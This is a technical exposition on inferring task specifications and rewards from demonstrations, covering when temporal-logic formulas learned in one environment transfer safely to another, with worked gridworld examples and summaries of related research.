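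The learner stops only when the remaining candidates are renamings of a single machine. In the bad-state case with a limit of four nodes, it would never stop, because many different machines would fit no matter how many queries it made. Shehab and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may be too strict and suggest stopping once all the candidates are policy-equivalent. They also caution that the method is not yet a complete practical solution, because it assumes a finite set of states and exact action probabilities.

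All the queries concern routes that the current environment allows. In World 1, a learner using this method could ask how the expert behaves after any route over plain, red or yellow tiles, but not after a route that includes a blue tile. Shehab and colleagues also recovered the patrol machine in a grid with irregularly shaped rooms, but they treated it as a separate learning problem and did not combine evidence from the two layouts.

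## When the ambiguity is harmless and when a new environment makes it matter

Choosing the wrong formula does not always cause harm. Demonstrations in World 1 cannot show whether the task forbids water, but an agent that stays in World 1 never comes near water. The choice matters when the agent can produce a trace that satisfies one formula and violates another. That can happen because the environment has changed or because a planner chooses a route the demonstrators avoided.

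### Equal success under every policy

A planner takes a formula and an environment and looks for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. Write Pr(φ | π, M) for the probability that policy π produces a trace in M that φ accepts. If φ and ψ are environment-equivalent in M and runs are finite, this probability is the same for both formulas, whatever the policy:

1. Pr(φ | π, M) is a sum with one term for each trace that φ accepts, namely the probability that π produces that trace.
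2. Impossible traces contribute zero, so only the traces in φ ∩ Poss(M) count.
3. φ ∩ Poss(M) and ψ ∩ Poss(M) are the same set, so the sum for ψ has the same nonzero terms.
4. Therefore Pr(φ | π, M) = Pr(ψ | π, M).

Every policy, including one that is randomized or depends on the whole history, gets the same score under both formulas. The same policies are therefore optimal, and this ambiguity is harmless when planning in M. A planner that breaks ties by path length or energy use also behaves the same under both formulas, because neither quantity depends on the formula. For infinite runs, the result holds whenever the formulas agree almost surely.

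In the proof, a run either succeeds or fails, but some planners also use the margin by which it does so. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses such a measure, called robustness, which is positive when a run satisfies the formula, negative when the run violates it, and larger when the run satisfies the formula by more. Environment-equivalent formulas can have different margins on the same run.

Suppose a robot with a top speed of 3 must stop within 2 metres of a charger, and its final distance from the charger is 3 minus its speed. One rule also requires a speed below 4, and another requires a speed below 10. The robot can never break either limit, so both rules accept exactly the same runs and are environment-equivalent. A planner that maximises the smaller of the distance and speed margins would still drive at 2.5 under the limit of 4, which leaves a margin of 1.5 on both requirements,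 and at 3 under the limit of 10.

### Avoided traces offer no such protection

A and B disagree on the sequence "red, yellow", which is possible in World 1. The demonstrator's policy of walking over plain to yellow satisfies both formulas with probability 1. But a planner compares all policies, not just the demonstrator's, and A gives it no basis for preferring plain to red.

The loss is the best achievable probability of satisfying the true formula minus the probability under the planner's policy. If B is the true formula and the planner uses A in the environment where the demonstrations took place, crossing red gives a loss of 1, and choosing between the two routes at random gives a loss of 0.5. If red is a shortcut and the planner breaks ties by distance, it crosses red on every run.

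The ambiguity becomes a risk when an agent uses the inferred formula to find new behaviour, which is a common reason for inferring a formula. An agent that copies the demonstrator's actions avoids this risk as long as it copies accurately, because it stays on the demonstrated routes.

### Disagreements that the agent seldom reaches

Some environments fall between these two cases because the disputed traces are possible but unlikely. Let φ be the true formula, ψ the learned one, and M′ the environment where the agent will work. Suppose every policy in M′ has probability at most ε of producing a trace in the disagreement set D(φ, ψ). Then any policy's success probabilities under the two formulas differ by at most ε, because only traces in that set can cause a difference.

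Let π* be the best policy for the true formula and π̂ the best policy for the learned one. Leaving M′ out of the notation:

Pr(φ | π̂) ≥ Pr(ψ | π̂) − ε ≥ Pr(ψ | π*) − ε ≥ Pr(φ | π*) − 2ε

The first and last steps switch between the formulas, and each loses at most ε. The middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy for ψ. Planning with the wrong formula therefore loses at most 2ε.

The loss can reach this limit. Suppose going left satisfies both formulas 50% of the time and only the true one a further 2% of the time. Going right satisfies both 48% of the time and only the learned one a further 2%. Both actions then satisfy the learned formula 50% of the time, but going left satisfies the true one 52% of the time and going right 48%. With ε = 0.02, a planner that breaks the tie by going right loses 0.04.

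If one formula is stricter than the other, as C is stricter than B, the limit falls to ε. When the learned formula is stricter, every trace that satisfies it also satisfies the true formula, so the first step adds nothing to the limit. When the learned formula is looser, the last step adds nothing.

For example, World 4 is World 1 with a gap in the wall, so an agent that steps towards the plain tile slips onto blue 2% of the time. From blue, the agent can move to yellow or stay, as it can from the other tiles. It cannot choose to step onto blue, so the highest probability of producing "blue, yellow" is 0.02. The general bound on the loss is 0.04, and the tighter bound for nested formulas is 0.02.

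If the planner learned B but the true specification is C, the actual loss is 0. The planner heads for plain and then for yellow, which satisfies C 98% of the time. A planner given C could do no better, because it could not prevent the slip either.

The opposite mistake, learning C when B is true, can cause a small loss. Under C, the run has failed once the agent slips onto blue, so going on to yellow gains nothing. The planner loses 0.02 if it stays on blue, because under B that turns a success into a failure. It loses 0.01 if it chooses at random between staying and moving, and nothing if it goes on to yellow anyway.

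The test for environment-equivalence checks whether any path in the combined graph leads to a disagreement. A program can calculate ε from the same graph by finding the highest probability with which any policy can reach a disagreement. If the true formula is unknown, the largest ε between the learned formula and any remaining candidate is a safe choice.

A large ε does not mean the loss will be large. In World 2 an agent can always produce "blue, yellow", so ε is 1, but a planner that happens to choose plain tiles loses nothing there.

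### Training fixes no verdict on a new trace

Suppose a trace t is impossible in the training environment M but possible in M′. Take any specification ψ, and let ψ′ be the same specification with the opposite verdict on t. The two are environment-equivalent in M, so by the proof above every policy in M has the same chance of satisfying each. A demonstrator who knows the layout and cares only about success therefore behaves the same way under both. If a teacher marks runs as passes or failures, the marks also agree, because t never occurs. The recordings X are equally likely under ψ and ψ′, and Bayes' rule gives:

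Pr(ψ | X, M) / Pr(ψ′ | X, M) = Pr(ψ) / Pr(ψ′)

Training does not change the ratio for any finite trace that M′ newly allows. The same is true for any set of such traces, which matters because a specification can reverse several verdicts at once.

When the wall is removed, the learner's verdict on "blue, yellow" will come from its prior or from the list of formulas it may consider. If the list contains only A and B, which both accept the trace, the learner will treat water as safe with complete confidence. If the list contains only C and stricter formulas, the learner will be equally confident that the task forbids water.

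The vocabulary has the same effect. A learner with names for red and yellow, but not for blue or plain, can only write formulas that treat blue tiles like plain ones. This works well if the blue tiles are carpet, but badly if they are deep water. Such restrictions let a learner generalise and may be correct, but the evidence for them must come from outside the demonstrations in M.

### Neither formula is always the safer choice

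When the evidence cannot settle whether something is forbidden, treating it as forbidden to be cautious reduces the loss in some environments but not in others. Two more worlds show this for a learner that trained in World 1 and could not tell B from C.

World 3 is the same as World 2, except that an agent trying to move from plain to yellow succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise stays on plain. Moves from red and blue to yellow never fail. If the learner chose B, the planner takes the blue route, which always satisfies B. If C is the true formula, this route never satisfies it, while the plain route would have satisfied it 90% of the time, so the loss is 0.9. If the learner chose C and B is the true formula, the planner takes the plain route, which satisfies B 90% of the time, while the blue route would always have satisfied it, so the loss is 0.1.

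Wrongly assuming that the task forbids water loses less here than wrongly assuming that it allows water, but only because the plain route is reliable. If that route succeeds with probability p, wrongly choosing B loses p and wrongly choosing C loses 1 − p. At p = 0.3 the losses are 0.3 and 0.7, so wrongly choosing C, the stricter formula, loses more.

In World 5, the first tile can be red or blue but not plain, and moves never fail. No possible trace satisfies C, so a planner that uses C has no basis for preferring one policy to another. If it acts at random, it steps onto blue half the time and from there moves to yellow half the time, which satisfies B in a quarter of runs. If B is true, the agent could have succeeded every time, so the loss from choosing C is 0.75. Choosing B when C is true loses nothing, because no policy could have satisfied C.

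| World | Change from World 1 | Loss if B learned, C true | Loss if C learned, B true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | blue is open | 0 to 1, depending on how the planner breaks ties | 0 |
| 3 | blue is open, and plain to yellow works 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2% chance of slipping onto blue | 0 | 0 to 0.02, depending on what the agent does after a slip |
| 5 | blue is open and plain is closed | 0 | 0.75 for a random agent |

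A zero in the table means the agent did as well as possible on a pass-or-fail scale. In World 5, an owner who believes in C might prefer a robot that fails on red to one that fails in the water, but both runs count equally as failures under C.

### What brings disputed traces within reach

An owner can close a door, disable an action or make a slippery floor less slippery without separating B from C, as long as this allows no new trace. Other changes can bring a disputed trace within reach:

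- **New dynamics.** Removing the wall in World 1 lets the agent choose blue, and a slip can carry it there by accident.
- **A new start state.** If someone sets the agent down on the blue tile behind the wall, "blue, yellow" becomes possible although every wall and door is unchanged.
- **New labels.** A burst pipe may flood the plain tile. The agent moves exactly as before, but its usual route now produces "blue, yellow".
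- **Longer runs.** With a third step, the agent might continue from yellow to a blue tile behind it. The trace "plain, yellow, blue" satisfies B but not C.
- **A more able agent.** A drone can fly over a wall that stopped the demonstrator. Its extra actions make new traces possible even though the building is the same.
- **An error in the model.** The wall may have had a gap that the learner's map left out. In that case, the disputed trace was possible all along.

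The loop-cutting argument limits the length of the shortest trace that separates two formulas, so if training allowed runs of every length up to that limit, formulas that agree on all of them also agree on longer runs. The two-step runs in World 1 are too short to guarantee this in a world where the agent can keep walking.

A modelling error also distorts the evidence the learner already has. Suppose the wall had a gap that the demonstrator knew about but the map left out. Five runs over plain would then favour C over B, as they do in World 2, but the learner would conclude that they favour neither. The opposite error is just as serious, because if the map shows a gap that does not exist, the learner will treat five forced choices as strong evidence that the task forbids water.

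For traces that were possible but unreached, even a change in the effort a route takes can make the ambiguity matter. If someone lays a smooth path over the red tile, a planner that uses A and saves effort will start crossing red, although World 1 still allows the same traces.

### Rewards can fail without any new transition

Reward learning has the same difficulty with unfamiliar states. Skalse and colleagues note that if the states reachable in training and deployment are very different, the learned reward will depend mostly on the learner's built-in biases. They also prove that much smaller changes can cause similar problems.

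Their theorem concerns redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average in the training environment the same. If we choose any average reward for each state-action pair whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments, a single redistribution of the true reward produces all of these averages in the new environment. Because the averages in the training environment don't change, no amount of data from optimal or near-optimal demonstrators there can distinguish the redistributed reward from the true one.

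The proof comes down to two equations for each state and action. Suppose an attempt to reach yellow succeeds half the time in training, and the true reward is 10 for success and 0 for slipping. The average is 5. In deployment the attempt succeeds 90% of the time, so its true average is 9. To make the learned average −10 instead, find a reward x for success and y for slipping such that:

0.5x + 0.5y = 5

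0.9x + 0.1y = −10

The solution is x = −13.75 and y = 23.75. This reward fits the training data perfectly, but under it a safer floor counts against trying. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the size of the change in probabilities doesn't matter. If the dynamics differ in even one state, the rewards that fit the training data always include two that are as far apart in the new environment as possible, measured by a distance from the STARC family.

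Their example is a grid where moves are slippery in training but reliable in deployment. In training, an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. With these slips, two different reward functions both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. On the reliable grid, one favours going right and the other favours going left.

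This can happen if the misleading reward gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move right, with the signs reversed for moves left. Every move on the reliable grid was already possible on the slippery one.

Changing the discount factor has a similar effect because of potential shaping. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at a middle state on the way. With a training discount of 0.9, shaping can add 900 for entering the middle state and subtract 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. These cancel in training because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. With a discount of 0.8, the detour earns a bonus of 900 − 0.8 × 1,000 = 100. A specification evaluated without discounting avoids this problem.

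The redistribution theorem applies only when the reward can vary with the next state. Skalse and colleagues point out that redistribution cannot change anything if the reward depends only on the current state and action. Restricting the reward this way is an assumption about the true reward, and it may be wrong if the demonstrator values the outcome.

It also leaves some potential shaping in place, which can still mislead an agent after the environment changes. The earlier shaped reward for World 1 gives 9 for the action that leads to plain. If the change makes that action lead to a dead end where the run stops, the agent still gets 9 for taking it.

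These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate discuss how assumptions about the true reward could improve on them. If the true reward is probably simple and the learner prefers simple rewards, the learned reward can be close to the true one with high probability, provided the demonstrator model is accurate enough for rewards of that kind. A prior over formulas helps in the same way when the traces are new.

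### Do formulas transfer better than rewards?

When only the probabilities of moves change, environment-equivalent formulas have an advantage over rewards that fit the same demonstrations. The set of possible traces stays the same, so the formulas still agree on every run and have the same optimal policies.

Learning a formula only up to environment-equivalence is a problem when chance affects the outcome. Suppose an agent chooses between two fair coins and the trace records only heads or tails. Demonstrations cannot show which side counts as success, because both coins have the same odds. If the first coin later lands heads 90% of the time and the second lands tails 90% of the time, an agent with the wrong formula picks the wrong coin and succeeds 10% of the time instead of 90%, even though the possible traces have not changed.

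The advantage also comes more from judging each run only as accepted or rejected than from using logic. A reward learner that considers only rewards of 1 for an accepted run and 0 for a rejected one has the same candidates as a specification learner, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses. For example, neither can learn from training in World 1 what to do about water.

In the charging-tile example of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the new environment changes the distance to a charger. They fitted a reward to three features: whether a tile is red, whether it is yellow and whether the agent is wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, removing one charging tile made the best path cross lava, although a safe path to another charger remained. A different discount factor could have fixed the problem, but they object that someone would then have to supervise learning that should be automatic.

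A simplified version shows why the reward failed. Suppose reaching a charger earns 10, discounted by a factor of 0.69 for each step after the first. The nearest safe charger is three steps away, and a two-step route to another charger crosses lava on the first step. The safe route is worth 10 × 0.69² ≈ 4.8, and the lava route is worth 6.9 minus the penalty for lava. Any penalty above about 2.1 keeps the agent off the lava, so a learner might settle on 4. If someone removes the nearest safe charger and the next safe one is eight steps away, the safe route is worth only about 0.7. The penalty would now have to exceed about 6.2 to keep the agent off the lava, so an agent with a penalty of 4 crosses it.

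A robot following the formula "reach yellow and never touch red" would still take the safe route, since the formula gives no credit for arriving early. But Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues programmed that formula into the robot in advance and used demonstrations to learn only the extra rule about drying off before recharging. They argue that the combined formula still forces the robot to do both tasks in the changed grid, but they do not report a run there.

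The example therefore compares a learned reward with a rule that people wrote. A fairer test would compare a reward and a formula learned from the same recordings. If the learned formula were A, it would do worse than the learned reward, because A does not penalize lava.

Chou and colleagues also argue that learned rewards can transfer poorly, for example from one kitchen to another, because they may overfit to details of the training environment. In *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, a longer journal version of the same work, Chou, Ozay and Berenson repeat the argument for a delivery robot that moves between storage areas. Both papers use this argument to motivate learning formulas. The conference paper's main comparison doesn't test the claim about rewards, because it is with TeLEx, another method for learning temporal formulas.

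One experiment shows how a learned formula can fail to transfer. A robot had to fetch a mug, go to the coffee machine and then go to a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From a demonstration on one floor plan, the method learned to avoid the obstacles, to visit the mug before the coffee machine, and to reach both the coffee machine and the goal. It did not learn to visit the coffee machine before the goal, because the best path on that floor plan was equally long with or without that rule.

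On a second floor plan, the correct order required the robot to double back, so going to the goal first was shorter. A planner that used the first formula there and minimised path length would have sent the robot to the goal before the coffee. With demonstrations from both floor plans, the method recovered the full task, and Chou and colleagues then used the result to plan in a new environment.

They also assumed that the locations of the mug, coffee machine, goal and obstacles on each floor plan were known, so the formula can refer to "the coffee machine" wherever it is. This accounts for part of the transfer, and it would also help a reward defined on the same labels.

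More recently, Cho and colleagues tested learned formulas after a change of environment. Their method alternates between two steps. First, a genetic algorithm recombines and mutates formulas to find one that accepts every expert run and rejects as many of the learning agent's earlier runs as possible. Then reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize a known task reward while obeying that formula, which produces new runs for the next round.

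Cho and colleagues report that their method learned and transferred temporal rules better than other constraint-learning methods on four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. They also transferred a learned rule to a real robot that had to keep a peg in contact with a shallow hole while inserting it, including a tilted hole that the robot had not encountered before. Transferring a learned rule is better evidence for transfer than transferring one written by hand. But since the task reward was known, the experiments compare ways of learning constraints, not learned formulas with learned rewards.

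The method's search can provide evidence about traces missing from the demonstrations, because a reward-seeking agent tries shortcuts that the experts avoided, but not about traces that the training environment makes impossible. In World 1, neither the experts nor the agent would ever touch blue (water), so "never red" and "never red or blue" would reject the same runs. The genetic algorithm also penalises larger formulas, so it would favour "never red", which allows water.

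Numerical thresholds create the same kind of ambiguity. Suppose the experts always pressed the peg with a force of at least 3 newtons, and every run that the formula should reject fell below 1 newton. Minimum forces of 1.5 and 2.5 newtons would then fit the training runs equally well. If a tilted hole limited the robot to 2 newtons, it could continue under the 1.5-newton threshold but not under the 2.5-newton one.

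## Evidence that separates the candidates, and planning without it

More recordings from World 1 cannot show whether the task forbids water, but recordings from another world can. Suppose the owner takes down the wall and the demonstrator again walks over plain to yellow five times. World 2 allows six traces, and a random agent produces each with probability 1/6. For a perfect demonstrator, the maximum-entropy model gives:

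| Task | Ways to succeed in World 2 | Probability of one run over plain | Probability of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1/3 | 1/243 |
| B | 2 | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column accounts for the earlier ratio of 32 to 1 in favour of C over B. If the three formulas are equally plausible at the start, C ends up with a probability of about 97%. If the task were B, there would be a 31/32 probability that the demonstrator crosses blue at least once in five runs, and a single successful crossing would rule out C.

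World 3 would distinguish task B from task C faster than World 2, because the blue route there is more reliable than the plain one. A demonstrator who maximises the chance of success goes over blue if the task is B and over plain if it is C, so one run is enough. In World 2, a demonstrator with task B has no reason to prefer blue, so the learner has to wait for one to happen to cross it. Both inferences still depend on the demonstrator model, since someone may avoid water only to keep their shoes dry.

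### Verdicts from several worlds

Suppose a teacher marks every possible run in worlds M₁ to Mₖ as a pass or a fail. Let U be the union of Poss(M₁) to Poss(Mₖ), which contains every trace that at least one of these worlds allows. The marks determine the task's verdict on every trace in U and on no other trace:

1. Two specifications φ and ψ receive the same marks in Mᵢ exactly when their disagreement set contains no trace in Poss(Mᵢ).
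2. They receive the same marks in all k worlds exactly when their disagreement set contains no trace in U.
3. Reversing a specification's verdict on any trace outside U therefore gives another specification that fits all the marks.

This leads to a condition for using the result in a new environment M′. All specifications that fit the marks are environment-equivalent in M′ exactly when

Poss(M′) ⊆ U

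If the condition holds, a planner in M′ may use any of the remaining specifications. Otherwise, M′ allows some trace on which two of them disagree. With a short list of candidates, it is enough to meet the weaker condition that no two remaining candidates disagree on any trace M′ allows.

Several worlds can together cover a new environment that none of them covers alone. The first tile can be plain or red in World 1, and red or blue in World 5. Between them, these two worlds allow all six traces of World 2, so a teacher who has marked every run in both has nothing left to mark in World 2. Marks from either world alone separate specifications into 16 classes, but marks from both separate them into 64, as many as marks from World 2 do.

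Covering every tile, or even every move, is not enough to separate the candidates. Suppose one training corridor runs red, plain, plain, yellow and another runs plain, plain, blue, yellow. A new corridor runs red, plain, blue, yellow. Each of its moves occurs in a training corridor, but the whole trace does not. A robot might survive heat or water alone but crack if it meets both. That robot's rule, "reach yellow, and never touch both red and blue", agrees with A in the training corridors but disagrees in the new one.

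A program can test the condition by treating each world as an automaton that accepts its possible traces. It then searches for a trace that M′ allows and no training world does. If it finds one, a person can mark that trace before the agent starts work.

### What choices alone can reveal

Demonstrators usually don't label traces as accepted or rejected. Suppose that for any two traces with the same start, an experimenter can build an environment where the agent chooses between them. If the agent always picks an accepted trace over a rejected one, and picks each some of the time when both are accepted or both are rejected, its choices distinguish any two different specifications except "true" and "false".

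To prove this, take two different specifications and a trace t on which they disagree. Let φ be the one that accepts t and ψ the one that rejects it.

1. If φ rejects some trace t′, offer t and t′. An agent with φ always takes t. An agent with ψ takes t′ at least some of the time, because t is no better for it than t′.
2. If φ rejects nothing but ψ accepts some trace t″, offer t and t″. An agent with φ is indifferent, and an agent with ψ always takes t″.
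3. Otherwise φ is "true" and ψ is "false". Both leave the agent indifferent between any two traces, so no offer can separate them.

To tell B from C, the experimenter can offer a choice between "plain, yellow" and "blue, yellow". An agent with task B may take either, but one with task C always takes "plain, yellow".

The experimenter can compare one fixed trace with each of the others instead of offering every pair. This takes n − 1 offers for n traces, or five for World 2. Any strict preference reveals the verdict on the fixed trace, and the other verdicts follow from it. The experimenter has to repeat each offer, because an indifferent agent may take the same trace several times by chance.

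Offering the demonstrator another option also distinguishes "the run ends on heads" from "the run ends on tails", which lead to the same behaviour when the demonstrator can only toss the coin. If the demonstrator may lay the coin down instead, the side they choose shows which outcome counts as success.

### Choosing environments to identify a reward

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask a similar question about rewards that depend only on the state. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if both have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states. This holds exactly when multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant turns one reward into the other. Potential shaping is excluded because a shaped reward generally depends on two successive states.

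A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so no experiment can rule it out. It corresponds to the specifications "true" and "false". Amin and Singh therefore require a learner to identify any non-constant reward, up to behavioural equivalence.

In their method, the experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one forever or move to the other. Each choice shows that the agent values the chosen state at least as much as the other, so repeated rounds find a best state and a worst one. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p.

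Suppose the worst state is worth 0, the best 1 and some other state 0.4. The agent takes the gamble at p = 1/2, refuses it at 1/4 and 3/8, and takes it at 7/16. These four environments narrow the state's value to between 0.375 and 0.4375. The searches for all states run at the same time, so with d states and a permitted error of ε, the method needs on the order of log(d/ε) environments. Identifying a specification requires no gambles, because all accepted traces have the same value, as do all rejected traces.

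Few experimenters can set the dynamics at will. When only a limited set of environments is available, Amin and Singh pick the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards in each round. They prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more rounds than the best possible plan to guarantee almost as much. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where the experimenter could add walls. The largest reward was 10, and even the best single-maze method misjudged some state's reward by more than 5.

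### Payments, mistakes and a second environment

An experimenter who cannot change the environment's layout may still be able to add to the demonstrator's reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person whose unknown reward stays the same across tasks, while each task adds a known reward. If the learner can choose the tasks freely, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log(1/ε).

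In World 1, a small bonus for crossing red would tempt a demonstrator with task A on every run, but not one who puts task B first. A bonus for crossing blue would change nothing, because no policy there reaches blue. More generally, Amin and colleagues prove that no choice of bonuses can reveal a change to the reward that affects all policies in a fixed environment equally.

They also consider tasks that the learner does not choose. For each task the learner proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true reward and acts on the reward at its centre. Each mistake rules out the rewards on one side of a cut through the centre, so the learner can shrink the ellipsoid. It makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, and in the worst case every method makes at least on the order of d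 log(1/ε). The learner may never identify the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, it stops learning once its policy for that task loses no more than ε.

A learner with a list of candidate formulas can get a similar guarantee by predicting each verdict by majority vote among them. Each corrected mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so a list of 930 formulas allows at most nine mistakes. With all 65,536 specifications of the two-tile sequences as candidates, there can be 16 mistakes, one for each sequence, because the verdict on one sequence gives no information about the others. These bounds don't account for how serious each mistake is, and a single wrong verdict about deep water could destroy the robot.

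Near-optimal demonstrators reveal more, and Cao and colleagues show that two environments can then be enough. In either environment, the demonstrator's policy leaves one free number per state. Since the reward is the same in both, the two expressions for it must be equal, which gives a set of linear equations for the free numbers. Let w and w̃ be functions that assign a number to each state. The method works if

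w(s) − γ × (the average of w over the next state in M) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × (the average of w̃ over the next state in M̃)

can hold for all states s and actions a only when w or w̃ is constant. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues caution that some pairs of environments meet the condition only narrowly, in which case small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

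Removing one wall does not meet this condition, because it changes only where one action leads from the start tile. If the discount factor stays the same and w̃ equals w, with equal values on blue and on the tile where the blocked move used to lead, the equation holds everywhere, whatever values w takes on the other tiles. Worlds 1 and 2 together can therefore distinguish B from C and still leave some potential shaping of the reward undetermined.

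### Rewards that no environment separates

Skalse and Abate give an example of two rewards that rank all policies in the same order under all dynamics, although shaping and scaling cannot turn one into the other. Both rewards are zero except for a single action in state s₁. Under R₁, the action earns 1 if the agent remains in s₁ and 0.5 if it moves to s₂. R₂ swaps the two numbers.

Whenever either outcome is possible, the action has a positive average reward under both R₁ and R₂. Both therefore rank policies by how often they take the action, with later uses counting for less. R₁ and R₂ give the higher reward to different outcomes, but the agent can choose only the action, so its behaviour never shows this difference. Amin and Singh's result does not cover the example because their rewards depend only on the state.

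Pass-or-fail verdicts avoid the problem. If 0.5 is replaced with 0 in both rewards, then in an environment where the action always leads to s₂, an agent with R₁ is now indifferent to the action, while an agent with R₂ takes it at every opportunity.

### Why no fixed number of environments covers all formulas

A reward on d states consists of d numbers, but a temporal formula can depend on events arbitrarily far in the future. If no run in a finite set of test worlds lasts more than N steps, then "reach yellow within N steps" and "reach yellow within N + 1 steps" get the same verdict on every run, even though they are different tasks. Adding worlds or allowing longer runs only moves the problem to a larger N. A single room with free movement and no time limit would allow every trace, but nobody could label all of the infinitely many runs.

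A limit on the size of the automaton makes the problem finite. Suppose one automaton recognises φ, another recognises ψ, and each has at most u nodes. For each j, two nodes from either automaton belong to the same group if they lead to the same verdicts on all continuations of up to j labels. Raising j by one can only split groups, and once a step splits none, no later step will. There are at most two groups at j = 0 and never more than 2u, the maximum number of nodes, so the splitting stops by j = 2u − 2.

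Two different tasks that need at most four nodes each therefore disagree on some trace with at most six labels after the start tile. With four colours, there are 5,461 such traces. A simulator could present them all, but few people would be willing to mark that many.

### Asking about runs that cannot happen

A person can judge a run that is impossible in every current environment. Someone who watches a simulated robot wade through blue to yellow, or reads a description of the run, can say whether the robot did the task. One answer separates B from C without any change to the building. If the person answers correctly 95% of the time, the answer favours one formula over the other by 19 to 1. The simulation or description has to be accurate, since a person who thinks the water is shallow may approve a run that would sink the robot.

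A program can find a useful question by searching the disagreement set of two candidates while ignoring the environment. With many candidates, it can look for a trace that about half of them accept, much as Shehab and colleagues chose their route queries.

Query learning makes this systematic. In Dana Angluin's classic 1987 scheme, the learner builds an automaton by asking whether the task accepts a particular trace and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the reply includes a trace it misclassifies. The questions aren't limited to traces that the walls allow, so the learner may well ask about "blue, yellow".

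A person can answer that question, but a learner that looks for answers by acting in World 1 cannot. What it records instead decides whether the task forbids water:

- If it records impossible traces as rejected, it learns the strictest specification in the class. For both B and C, this accepts only "plain, yellow". It would also reject a later run over a harmless green carpet.
- If it records them as accepted, it learns the loosest specification, which accepts even "blue, blue", a run that never reaches yellow.
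- If it leaves them blank and looks for the smallest automaton that fits, the answer depends on which automaton happens to be small.

Testing the finished automaton in World 1 would not expose an error in any of these cases.

The expert can also state the rule directly. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy let a person demonstrate a movement and then add formulas to it. They argue that some rules, such as a speed limit that applies only near fragile objects, are easy to say but would take very many demonstrations to show. In one of their examples, a person shows a robot how to pour and then adds that it must not tip the cup until it is close to the bowl.

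Their system turns each formula into a penalty that measures how far a movement is from satisfying it. A neural network learns movements that stay close to the demonstration while keeping the penalty low. During training, the system also searches for slightly different starting conditions under which the robot would break the rule, and trains on those. The robot then follows the stated rule more reliably, but this training cannot show whether the rule is the one the person meant.

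Demonstrations may not reveal such a mistake either. For example, an expert might leave out an "always", the most common error that Greenman and colleagues found, and write "not blue" instead of G(not blue). Every run in World 1 satisfies both versions, but in World 2 the mistaken one allows the robot to wade. Showing the expert a simulated run that satisfies one version but not the other would reveal the error.

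### Planning with a belief over formulas

Sometimes nobody is available to ask, and the agent has to act while both B and C remain possible. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, plan with a belief, which gives each candidate formula a probability. Their method runs an automaton for every formula alongside the environment and pays a reward once all the verdicts are settled. They propose four ways to calculate the reward:

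- Most likely: only the formula with the highest probability counts.
- Maximum coverage: all formulas count equally.
- Minimum regret: each formula counts in proportion to its probability.
- Chance constrained: the planner keeps the most likely formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, drops the rest, and weights those it kept by probability.

A satisfied formula adds to the reward, and a violated one subtracts the same amount. If a satisfied formula instead counts as 1 and a violated one as 0, policies rank the same way, and the minimum-regret score becomes an average chance of success.

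Suppose B and C each have probability 0.5 in World 3. The plain route satisfies both formulas 90% of the time, so it scores 0.9. The blue route always satisfies B and never satisfies C, so it scores 0.5. (With the original rewards of +1 and −1, the scores are 0.8 and 0.) The planner takes the plain route, which loses 0.1 compared with the best route if the task is B and nothing if it is C.

The same planner loses nothing in the other four worlds. In World 2 it takes plain, which satisfies both formulas. In World 4 it heads for plain and goes on to yellow if it slips into the water. In World 5 it crosses blue, because that satisfies B and no route satisfies C. Its largest loss across the five worlds is 0.1, compared with up to 1 for a planner that commits to B and 0.75 for one that commits to C and acts at random when it cannot succeed.

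If the plain route in World 3 worked only 60% of the time, the planner would still take it, and would lose 0.4 if the task were B. A planner that started with a prior probability of 0.95 for B would cross the water in World 3 instead.

The choice of criterion can also change the route. If B has probability 0.85, minimum regret favours the plain route by 0.9 to 0.85. The most-likely criterion uses only B and selects the blue route, as does the chance-constrained criterion with δ = 0.2. Maximum coverage depends on how many variants the list contains. With ten formulas that allow water and one that forbids it, the blue route satisfies ten on average and the plain route 9.9.

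Shah and colleagues compared three of the criteria on setting a dinner table with eight objects, three of which had to go down in a fixed order. The belief came from 30 demonstrations and covered 25 formulas. The true formula was only the fourth most likely, and the most likely one left out part of the required order. In 20,000 simulated runs per planner, the results were:

| Criterion | Formulas used | Automaton states | Violations | Different orders tried |
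|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |

Keeping just three formulas removed almost all the violations. Using all 25 removed a few more, but it required a much larger automaton and made the robot's behavior less varied, with only 1,962 of the 6,720 valid orders tried. In the worst case, the automaton grows exponentially with the number of formulas. On a real robot arm, the most-likely planner broke the rules in 8 of 20 runs, and the other planners never broke them.

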